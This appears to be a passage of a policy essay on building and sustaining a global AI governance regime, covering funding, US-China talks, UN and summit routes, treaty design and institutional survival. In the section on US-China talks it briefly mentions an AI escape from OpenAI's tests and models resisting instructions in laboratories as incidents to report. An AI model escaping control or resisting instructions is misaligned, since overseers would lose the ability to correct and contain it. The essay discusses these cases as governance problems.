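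The fund could also pay countries as they reach agreed targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. That discourages waste, but the poorest governments may need money before they can reach any target. A large first payment for staff and equipment, followed by smaller ones tied to results, would mostly solve this problem.

### Warning signs

Every three months, an AI body could publish a one-page account of who has paid, who is late and what each donation is for. Navarro proposes a similar payment calendar for the UN, so that late payers become visible before a crisis. The thresholds below are rough judgements for a $500 million body.

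| Warning sign | When to act | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Arrears exceed reserves | As soon as it happens | Stop new commitments and call a meeting of members |
| One donor pays for core work | Above 25% of any core programme | Move the work to the regular budget |
| Earmarks crowd out shared priorities | Above a third of total income | Refuse new earmarks until dues catch up |
| The budget falls behind the workload | Spending per inspected site drops for two years | Raise dues or publicly drop a task |
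| The body borrows to pay salaries | The first time | Publish a plan for paying the money back |

None of these figures would show whether staff had avoided offending a large payer before it complained. To make this easier to detect, the body could list every inspection and test it postponed for lack of money, with the country and company concerned. If the postponed work mostly involved the largest payers and their companies, outside auditors should find out who chose to postpone it and why.

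## Getting started while the United States and China compete

A global AI body with a sound budget still needs governments to found it, and the United States, which has the strongest AI companies, says it doesn't want one. In February 2026, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that AI rules must suit particular people and so must be local. He also said that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and isolates poorer countries, and that central control in the name of safety could become tyrannical.

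American policy has been less consistent than that speech suggests. The United States and China both signed the New Delhi summit's declaration (Brookings, *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*). In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in November, he said that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). On the same trip he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). He seems to object mainly to international bodies with authority over American companies, which leaves some room for a deal with Beijing.

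### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

| Date in 2026 | What they agreed | What they put in writing |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | To hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments | China's foreign ministry confirmed it |
| September, Washington | To exchange views on risks and benefits, and to open a channel for AI incidents | Both governments published nearly identical wording |
| November, Shenzhen | That humans should be involved in any major military action | Nothing; the US treasury secretary described it on television |
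| November, Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails", in Trump's words | No list of guardrails |

The September wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promises talks and a way to communicate but doesn't limit what either country may build. The military understanding is weaker still. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it. A government could also decide for itself which actions are "major". Joe Biden and Xi did better in November 2024, when both sides' written accounts said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

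The two countries have kept competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

China's stated aims fit a global regime more easily. It founded WAICO, voted for the UN Panel and accepts oversight within the UN. In July Xi said that no single country should dominate AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. In Shenzhen he told Trump that they should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But China wants to catch up, and its foreign ministry dismissed American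 calls to slow AI development as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, attribute this partly to fear that the United States wants to contain China's economy. They think China's position could change if Chinese developers saw dangerous behaviour in their own models.

Those American calls came from the companies themselves. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for tools to pace automated AI development. Leicht and Singer explain why the companies can't slow development alone. They would have to agree on how to define a slower pace, perhaps as a limit on computing power or on models' abilities,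 and have someone check that each of them complied. The US government would also have to let them coordinate without the threat of antitrust action, and impose the agreed limits on any company that refused them.

### Starting at the UN

António Guterres wants to start with every country, and on 23 November, at the end of the Bridgetown summit on AI safety in Barbados, he called on UN members to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", dpa-AFX reported. In September, the leaders of Finland and Norway had called for an institution that would go further, bringing states together when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The call doesn't define the thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight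 of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the call's first 22 signatories.

A UN process would give a voice to countries that smaller groups leave out, but it would be slow. The UN promised the Panel in the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, and the Panel published its first report 22 months later. Rules for developers would take longer, and the United States could ignore them or agree to take part only if they were weakened.

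Supporters can answer that a weak framework may grow stronger. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer didn't limit any chemicals, but the same governments agreed on cuts in Montreal two years later. They were responding to new evidence of a hole in the ozone layer and to the prospect of affordable substitutes. A framework on AI would need similar evidence of the danger and some safe way for developers to keep making money.

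### Starting with the two rivals

Guterres has also urged the United States and China to talk as the Americans and Soviets did during the Cold War. Two governments can move faster than 193, and by the 2025 estimate these two have about 90% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Their incident channel could be working within months if they agreed on what to report. An escape like the one from OpenAI's tests in 2026 is an obvious incident to include. Agreeing to report a model that resists instructions inside a laboratory would be harder, because the report would reveal something about the laboratory's work to a rival.

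If the United States and China made an agreement alone, other countries would have reason to fear that the two were protecting their joint lead. Others could join later, as more than 100 states did after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a partial ban on nuclear tests among themselves in 1963. But most of those states weren't conducting nuclear tests, so joining didn't require them to stop anything. An AI agreement would have to offer countries more, such as access to models or a share in running the monitoring.

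Mistrust between the two rivals is harder to overcome, but ChinaTalk argues that the United States needn't wait for it to fade. American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this advantage alone should put American laboratories 13 months ahead, and that Chinese companies recover about half of the gap by training on the outputs of American models. If American companies held each new model back for six more months of testing, Chinese companies would also have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

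That argument works better for delayed releases than for limits on computing power, which would reduce the United States' lead. It also relies on sparse evidence about how much China gains by copying. Still, it weakens the claim that the United States must wait for China to adopt a safety rule before adopting any of its own. One side could also take a reversible first step, such as a six-month testing period that would end unless China adopted something similar.

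### Using access to markets

Middle powers are states other than the United States and China with enough markets, money or technology to affect AI rules. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) argues that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members should open their markets only to AI companies that accept independent audits and pre-release testing. Together, these countries' economies are about as large as the US economy. Kratsios said that more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States.

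The Paris Call for AI Security could supply the conditions. It came out of President Macron's meeting on 9 November. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists the first signatories, which include six states and the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google or Meta. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders, and said that agreeing to the call's principles should be a condition for access to markets.

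According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), signatory developers promise to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and build in ways to interrupt them. Non-sensitive test results will go into a public repository. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister stressed that states could supervise models in different ways.

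Countries that exclude the best models may hurt themselves more than the developers. Their businesses would fall behind, and Washington might retaliate, as it threatened to do over the charge on shipping emissions. To reduce this dependence, Macron proposed at the UN that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open model, according to 정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*. That would take years. Countries could sooner begin with tests that the largest companies have already promised to accept, so that few of them have grounds to leave. Even then, rules on market access would do little about models that companies use only internally.

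### Founding a body at a summit

Governments can create a small body by declaration, without waiting for parliaments. Trager's proposed standards body would start this way, and it could be launched at either of two summits in 2027. The first is the next global AI summit, in Geneva in June, and LaForge and Orr want middle powers to arrive there with a common safety agenda and clear red lines. The second is the G20 leaders' summit on 27–28 November, where Britain, as host, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact", according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

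The compact has four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. Little else is settled, and Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* reports that Politico's sources expect Britain to avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin private talks instead. One source described the plan as almost a coalition of the willing.

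The G20 includes both the United States and China and works by consensus, so either could remove the compact's independent checks. Britain could avoid this by asking the G20 to endorse general principles while a smaller group founds the body. Burnham has admitted that the world can't wait until November 2027 to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Geneva is therefore the better place for a founding declaration, and more countries could join in Manchester.

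A declaration binds nobody, and the next government may ignore it. But members can make its standards binding through their own laws, which is how the Financial Action Task Force became influential. The danger is that members sign the declaration and then don't pass those laws.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

Some campaigners think testing and reporting rules would leave too much danger. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligence AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has also proposed a prohibition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute's president, Aguirre, wants every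 country to halt work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures asked for an international agreement on AI "red lines" by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached one.

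Nobody can test whether a system is superintelligent before it exists, so a treaty would have to ban an earlier step. A 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Leading developers already train with far more computing power, so they could no longer work as they do now, and companies and investors would fight the limit.

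Whether to accept that cost depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether anything milder would prevent it. The AI Security Institute told Burnham in a letter that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. That supports strict limits but doesn't establish how strict they need to be. A more achievable first version might ban a few practices, such as letting AI systems train their successors without human approval, and postpone the computing limit until inspectors have practised measuring computing use.

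The times and costs below are rough judgements.

| Route | Main supporters | First step | Likely time | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal UN process | Guterres, Barbados, Finland and Norway | A General Assembly resolution that names negotiators and a deadline | 2 years for a voluntary framework, 5 or more for a treaty | $5–10 million a year, plus travel for small delegations |
| United States and China first | Guterres and, for limited talks, both governments | A written definition of an AI incident | Months for a working channel, 2–4 years for limits that each can check | A few dozen officials and engineers, then hundreds of inspectors |
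| Conditional market access | LaForge and Orr, Macron | One set of tests that several markets accept | 1–3 years, since members must pass laws | $50–100 million a year for 50–100 large tests |
| Summit declaration | Trager; Britain may follow | A host, an interim head and a budget | 6–12 months | About $10 million in the first year, enough for 40 staff |
| Treaty prohibiting superintelligence | Miotti, Fukuyama, the Future of Life Institute | National bans with a shared definition | 2 years if both leading states want it, otherwise no foreseeable date | $300–700 million a year if inspectors visit 200 data centres |

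### How many countries must join

Most of these routes end in an agreement that takes effect once enough states have joined, and the number required matters. No world government exists to force states to stay in a treaty, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that every member prefers to stay in and every outsider prefers to stay out. In the 1990s, the economist Scott Barrett studied environmental treaties and found that self-enforcing agreements tend either to have few members or to require little of them.

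A simple version has 20 identical countries. Each country that adopts a deep measure, such as a strict limit on training, bears a burden of 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 4. If three countries adopt it, each receives 12, for a net gain of 2. If one of them leaves, the other two would each receive only 8, less than their burden, so they stop too, and the country that left loses its net gain. A fourth country would have a net gain of 6 if it joined, but it already gets 12 by staying out, so the agreement stops at three members.

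| | Deep measure | Shallow measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to each country that acts | 10 | 1 |
| Benefit to every country each time one acts | 4 | 0.06 |
| Members when the agreement is stable | 3 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gain to each member | 2 | 0.02 |
| Gain to each country if all 20 acted | 70 | 0.2 |

The shallow measure, perhaps a yearly report, attracts almost everyone because it would achieve little even if all 20 took part. So a long list of signatories is poor evidence that a treaty changes anything.

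An entry-into-force threshold can reduce free-riding. If the deep treaty binds nobody until all 20 countries have ratified it, no country can benefit from the others' restraint while staying out. Each gains 70 if all ratify and nothing if it refuses, so it joins. But the threat to abandon the treaty is hard to believe, because the other 19 would still gain 66 each by going ahead without a holdout. The holdout can therefore expect them to lower the threshold. If they keep it, a single refusal blocks the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force.

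An AI treaty's threshold for taking effect could include a share of computing power as well as a number of countries. If the United States has 75% of the total and China 15%, a treaty that requires 80% can't take effect without the United States but could without China. Any threshold above 85% needs both. That would suit an agreement against racing, because neither rival would be bound before the other. It would be a bad choice for a standards body, since either country could prevent it from opening. The Council of Europe requires only five ratifications and WAICO only three, so a handful of states can bring either treaty into effect while the ones that matter most stay outside.

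Trade measures can change the result. Suppose each member of the deep agreement restricts trade with outsiders, and each member's restrictions cost every outsider 1. Joining costs an outsider a net 6, which is the 10 it pays minus its own benefit of 4. With three members, an outsider loses only 3 in trade, so it stays out. With more than six, every outsider loses more by staying out than by joining. A threshold set just above six members would therefore let the agreement grow to all 20.

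The Montreal Protocol used both devices. It took effect in 1989, once at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals had joined, and it banned members from trading those chemicals with non-members. Members were willing to enforce the ban because it also protected their industries from competitors who ignored the rules.

AI meets those conditions only in part. A country that needs foreign chips, cloud services or customers would lose a lot by staying out. But the United States sells what the others need, so restrictions on it could hurt members more than they hurt the United States, and threatening them would not be very credible. Trade measures are therefore more likely to bring other countries into an agreement the United States has already joined than to force the United States to join one. An agreement between only the United States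 and China could still be worth having, at least until falling costs let others train dangerous models too.

### From the Baruch Plan to full inspections

After the Second World War, governments faced a similar choice between a strong regime and an early start. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for an international nuclear authority. Under the plan, no state could veto punishment for a breach, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. A UN commission approved the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

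The second attempt began by offering states benefits. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would share nuclear materials for peaceful use. The IAEA opened in July 1957, and for years it inspected only particular plants and materials, mostly those that states had received on condition of inspection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in March 1970, introduced inspection of all nuclear material in a country, called full-scope safeguards. The agency settled the standard inspection agreement in 1971, 25 years after Baruch's speech, and by then Britain, France and China had also tested bombs.

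This history suggests starting with a modest institution that gives its members some benefit and can take on stronger powers later. It also suggests that a plan is likely to fail if one rival must give up its advantage before the other does, or must trust the other to do so later. Both sides could avoid part of that problem by taking small, reversible steps at the same time.

Starting slowly did harm even with nuclear weapons, and it may do more with AI, which could change radically in a fraction of those 25 years. Sharing the technology first also did harm. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI regime could offer access through monitored cloud services, which suppliers can restrict after misuse, instead of giving away model weights, which they can't take back.

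AI is easier to govern than nuclear weapons in some ways. In 1946 the Soviet Union couldn't find out how useful inspections would be without accepting them, but American and Chinese engineers can practise inspections on ordinary data centres that hold no military secrets. The leading AI companies are also asking for rules. However, the companies asking for a slower pace are still earning money from the race, whereas nuclear weapons made no profits for anyone who had to give them up.

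### A sequence for 2027 and 2028

Governments could start several of these routes at once. A standards body and shared tests can go ahead without the United States or China, while the incident channel needs only those two. The cheap and reversible steps come first below.

| By | Step | Sign that it has stalled |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | The United States and China write down what counts as an AI incident and begin monthly tests of their channel | There is no shared definition, or two tests in a row go unanswered |
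| May 2027 | Companies that signed the Paris Call put their first test results in the public repository | Fewer than half have posted anything |
| September 2027 | After the Global Dialogue in May, the General Assembly names negotiators for the Bridgetown framework and gives them a deadline | A resolution welcomes the idea but nobody chairs the talks |
| September 2027 | At least ten states that founded a standards body in Geneva in June have given it a host, an interim head and $10 million | The body has a logo and a website but no money or staff |
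| November 2027 | G20 members in Manchester agree to report serious incidents and accept independent testing | The compact keeps "human control" but drops the independent checks |
| June 2028 | Several large markets have passed laws that admit only models tested to the new standards | Each government is waiting for another to legislate first |
| December 2028 | American and Chinese specialists have watched a practice inspection in each other's country and drafted limits that take effect only when both join | Neither government has named a data centre by the middle of the year |

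If the first step stalls, the last will probably fail too, though the steps in between could continue. In that case, the two governments should try something smaller, such as exchanging test methods for a single kind of risk. The United States elects a new president in November 2028, so the standards body should keep a place open for the country and let American experts take part in the meantime.

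## Keeping the regime working for decades

Governments that set up an AI body in 2027 may still need it in 2077, when few of its founders will be alive and the systems they worried about will be long obsolete. If a regime has the same chance p of breaking down every year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of lasting 50 years is about 60%. It falls to about 36% with a yearly risk of 2%, and to about 8% with a yearly risk of 5%.

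The formula assumes that the risk is constant and that each year is independent of the others. Real risks are probably higher at first, because a new institution has few staff and no track record. Suppose the yearly risk is 4% for the first 20 years and 0.5% for the next 30. The chance of lasting 50 years is then 38%. Halving the early risk raises it to 57%, but halving the later risk raises it only to 41%. Years aren't independent either, since a war can endanger every institution for a decade.

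Dividing the work among several bodies helps only if the regime can work without some of them. If three bodies are all essential and each has an independent 1% risk of failing each year, the chance that all three last 50 years is 22%.

### How international bodies die

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had dissolved, merged, been replaced by a successor or shown no activity for ten years. These had lasted 23 years on average, though a new body's life expectancy is probably longer, because the average leaves out the organisations that survived. Cooperation can also continue after an organisation ends, since 101 of the 218 merged with another body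 or had a successor. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired.

The risk of an organisation dying has varied widely by decade. About 5% of existing organisations died in the 1980s (0.5% a year), compared with 29% in the 1940s (3.4% a year). An organisation would have a 77% chance of lasting 50 years at the 1980s rate and an 18% chance at the 1940s rate. Most deaths came early in an organisation's life, and the risk levelled off after about 50 years.

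Organisations with worldwide membership survived better than regional ones, and technical or scientific ones better than most others. Security organisations were the most likely to die without a successor. The pattern was similar around the First World War, when 16 of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914 died during the war or in the decade after it. These included both security organisations but only two of the 19 technical ones. The survivors had 14 members on average, while those that died had seven. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that a large membership may be partly a result of an organisation's success.

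A body that sets AI testing standards therefore has better prospects than an agreement between rivals not to race. It would be sensible to keep standards and incident reports in an organisation that could continue if that agreement collapsed. But many of the longest-lived organisations, such as the Universal Postal Union, survived partly because their work had little effect on the balance of power, which won't be true of much AI governance. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found that major organisations die less often than minor ones, but that 21 have still died since 1815.

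### Alive on paper

Some organisations survive without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organisations that promoted free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. She counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded with each other at least as much as their wealth, distance and cultural ties would predict. A "zombie" stayed active, but its members traded less than that. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

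Organisations whose staff could act independently were more likely to be alive, and so were those with headquarters in attractive cities. Gray measured a city's attractiveness by the hardship pay the US State Department gives its employees there. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM, for example, has struggled to fill senior posts in Georgetown, Guyana. Trade depends on much besides a secretariat, and hardship pay is only an indirect measure of staff quality. The study is therefore stronger evidence that stagnation is common than that moving to a more attractive city would reverse it.

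A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026), recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and output with its own past record. If meetings continue while output falls, the organisation is probably stagnating, and the next step is to find out why. More staff will help if members want action that the secretariat can't deliver, but not if the members can't agree.

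Keeping a dormant institution can be useful. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation coordinated American aid after the Second World War. It lost its main purpose when the aid ended, but its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD, whose AI principles governments now use. An AI inspectorate would be harder to keep dormant for several years until it had a new purpose, because many evaluators would leave and the others' skills would go out of date.

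### When members leave

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies and agreements. The list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes the climate and biodiversity panels that people often compare with the UN Panel. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, the United States is the first country to announce that it will leave the UN climate convention. That exit takes effect on 27 February 2027. In September the United States left the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to the Associated Press's *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026).

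A withdrawal may last only as long as the government that ordered it. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021, according to Al-Shorouk, an Egyptian newspaper. It left again in January 2026, which made it the only country to have quit twice (Schonhardt, 2026, *So long, Paris*).

Most organisations survive such departures. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, a draft study by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas of withdrawals between 1815 and 2014, found that one in six preceded the organisation's death. The risk rose when a larger share of the members left, but not after a single departure. The League of Nations had 58 members at its height and 23 when it dissolved. But organisations tended to survive better after the dominant power in their region left, perhaps because the remaining members made reforms to win it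 back. During Trump's first term, the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, then stayed after members agreed to reforms.

This finding is somewhat reassuring about a standards body, since other countries could keep testing models without the United States. It offers very little reassurance about an agreement against racing, because those countries couldn't stop a race by restraining only themselves.

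A notice period for withdrawal gives members time to negotiate and voters time to change the government. In 2025 Hungary, under Viktor Orbán, gave a year's notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court. His successor, Péter Magyar, cancelled the withdrawal days before it would have taken effect on 2 June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Prime Minister Magyar stops Hungary's withdrawal from the ICC*.

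If a government with a four-year term gives notice of withdrawal at a random moment, a one-year notice period has a 25% chance of including the next election, and a two-year period has a 50% chance. A new president can avoid an election under either period by giving notice within a week or so of taking office, as Trump did with the Paris agreement in January 2025. Two years would still be a reasonable minimum for limits on advanced AI, provided that inspections continue until the last day. Otherwise a departing state could begin racing while its rivals were still bound.

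### Changing rules without a new treaty

A treaty amendment might take five years. In that time, the software tasks that AI can finish would become almost 400 times as long if their length doubled every seven months, which is the slower of the rates that the UN Panel cites (the faster is every four months). A treaty should therefore contain the regime's purposes and powers, and leave numbers and test methods to faster procedures.

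| Tool | Case | Time it took | Danger of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical annex | Airlines had to track their planes more closely after Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014 | 20 months to adopt the rule, 56 until it applied | A few specialists, some from industry, write rules for everyone |
| Tacit acceptance | Ship emission limits for the North-East Atlantic, adopted in spring 2026 | At least 16 months after adoption | Silence binds governments that lack the staff to object |
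| Adjustment | Montreal Protocol members agreed in September 2007 to phase out a group of chemicals faster | 8 months | A majority tightens a rule to hurt a rival |
| Scientific advisory board | The chemical weapons agency's board advised on the type of nerve agent used in Salisbury in March 2018 | 4 months to give advice, 27 until new controls applied | Governments or employers steer the experts |
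| Emergency powers | The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020 | One month after the first reports from China | The emergency never ends |
| Expiry date | New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons from 2011 | 10 years, plus one extension of 5 | A member demands concessions in return for renewal |

ICAO's council can change aviation's technical annexes by a two-thirds vote, and the change takes effect unless most member states object. A country that can't comply has to say so publicly. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) treats ICAO's standard-setting as a function that AI also needs. An AI annex could hold the computing threshold and the list of required tests.

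Shipping treaties can be amended by tacit acceptance, which means that an amendment adopted by members takes effect on a set date unless enough of them object. BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, puts the earliest date at 16 months after adoption. In that time, the length of the software tasks that AI can finish would grow five to 16 times. A three-month period would suit AI better, with free technical advice for small governments so that when they don't object, it is because they agree.

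Tacit acceptance saves time only after members have agreed on a rule. The plan to charge ships for their emissions stalled before that point. Members voted 57 to 49 in October 2025 to postpone it, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*, and some countries that had supported the plan in April abstained after American threats. Opponents also wanted each state to accept the plan explicitly, a procedure that rarely succeeds, according to the Ammonia Energy Association's *IMO*. By May 2026, 55 countries were speaking in favour of the plan and 51 wanted to reopen or weaken it (Schandert, 2026, *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*). At the same meeting, members adopted the North-East Atlantic emission limits.

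Members of the Montreal Protocol can adjust the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, if necessary by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The new limits bind all members, including those that voted against them. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members agreed on an amendment for hydrofluorocarbons in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019.

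An AI treaty could treat lowering its computing threshold as an adjustment, and adding a rule on AI systems that train their successors as an amendment. It should limit how far members can move the threshold in a year. Without that limit, a majority could quickly extend a rule for a few frontier developers to every university.

A scientific board can help justify a change but can't force governments to act. The chemical weapons agency's board gave its advice in July 2018, and members took another 16 months to add the nerve agents to the treaty's list. They might have moved faster if the treaty had required a vote within, say, 60 days of the advice.

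Emergency powers are the fastest tool and the easiest to misuse. The WHO's emergency recommendations lapse after three months unless its head renews them, but renewal can become routine. The emergency it declared over polio in May 2014 was still in force in 2025. The head of an AI regime might be allowed to suspend the use of one dangerous model for 14 days, and the council could extend the suspension by a two-thirds vote. Each further extension would require a larger majority, and the developer would receive compensation if the alarm proved false.

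Expiry dates force members to reconsider a rule, but they also let one state end it by doing nothing. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. A safer arrangement for limits on AI would keep the old rule in force for a year or two while members negotiated its replacement.

### When the leading countries change

A regime that reserves seats for today's leading AI states needs a way to take those seats back. It took a war to change the membership of the commission that managed shipping on the Danube. After the First World War, the victors removed Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks the commission survived partly because it provided services that governments couldn't easily replace.

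Peaceful changes can be very slow. IMF members agreed in December 2010 to give more voting power to emerging economies, but the change did not take effect until January 2016, mainly because the US Congress delayed its approval. An AI treaty could avoid such delays by recalculating council seats every three years under a published formula, with no vote. The founders would find this easiest to accept before anyone knew who would lose a seat.

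### People not yet born

Future people can't vote or pay dues, and ordinary budgeting gives their interests little weight. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $1 billion of damage in 50 years counts as $87 million today. Governments have tried three main ways to correct for this.

Commissioners for future generations represent people who can't yet speak for themselves. Wales has had one since 2016. In 2019 its government cancelled a motorway that the commissioner had opposed, but the first minister mainly cited cost and environmental damage, so it is unclear how much the commissioner's opposition mattered. Such offices are also easy to abolish. Israel's parliament created one in 2001 with the power to ask for time to review bills, and let it lapse after one five-year term. Hungary merged its independent commissioner into a general ombudsman's office in 2012.

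Long-term budget rules have moved far more money. Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund and aims to spend only the expected return, now about 3% of the fund a year. Governments spent more than that during the pandemic, but most of the fund remains for later generations. It is hard to know how much Norwegians would have saved without the rule.

The clearest evidence of a changed decision comes from Germany, whose constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations. In March 2021 the constitutional court found that the climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions to the years after 2030. Within three months parliament had raised its 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55% to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. However, the successful claimants were young people already alive, and the court did not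 grant rights to the unborn.

An AI regime could combine these approaches. The treaty could require members to consider long-term effects before making any decision that would be hard to reverse, and a commissioner could take them to an independent tribunal if they didn't. The treaty itself should set the commissioner's term and budget, so that a majority unhappy with the commissioner couldn't easily cut either.

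### The danger of lasting too long

A durable regime could preserve its founders' mistakes. A licensing rule that seems prudent in 2027 might protect the same few companies from competition for decades. A would-be dictator would also want control of a body that could shut down data centres anywhere. Past rulers needed many officials and soldiers to cooperate, any of whom might refuse. With capable AI, a small group could enforce its orders with far fewer people.

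Older institutions give some grounds for this worry. The UN Charter has named the same five permanent members of the Security Council since 1945, and each can block any amendment that would remove its veto. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The extension protected a useful treaty, but countries without nuclear weapons could no longer demand faster disarmament as a condition of renewing it.

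Making rules easier to change helps members fix bad rules, but it also makes good rules easier to spoil. Suppose the founding rules have an 80% chance of being good, and members review them every ten years. Under an easy amendment procedure, each review has a 50% chance of fixing bad rules and a 5% chance of spoiling good ones. Under a strict procedure, the chances are 10% and 1%. After three reviews, the rules have a 90% chance of being good under the easy procedure and 83% under the strict one. But if easy reviews spoiled good rules 15% of the time, the chance under the easy procedure would fall to 77%, below that of the strict one. The choice depends on how far members trust future majorities, so basic protections such as the right to a hearing should be harder to change than technical limits.

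Courts can protect people from an international body as well as from their own government. In October 2001 a UN committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and governments froze his assets. In 2008 the EU's highest court ruled that the EU had denied him a proper chance to defend himself. The Security Council created an ombudsperson for such cases the next year, and the committee removed Kadi from the list in 2012. A company that an AI regime shuts down would need a ruling on its appeal within weeks, so the regime should have a tribunal from the start.

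Exit rights also limit abuse, because members can abandon a regime that others have captured. But they conflict with the long notice periods that an agreement not to race needs. One compromise would let a state leave sooner if the tribunal found that the regime had exceeded its powers. Term limits matter most for the head of the secretariat. A single seven-year term would remove the temptation to please large members before a reappointment vote.

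Scheduled reviews give critics a regular opportunity to propose changes, and the UN Panel will soon face one. Governments will review the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, in the UN General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Under Assembly resolution 79/325, they may use that review to decide whether the Panel and the Global Dialogue should continue on their present terms. The Panel should have published two annual reports by then, and its first members will still have more than a year to serve.

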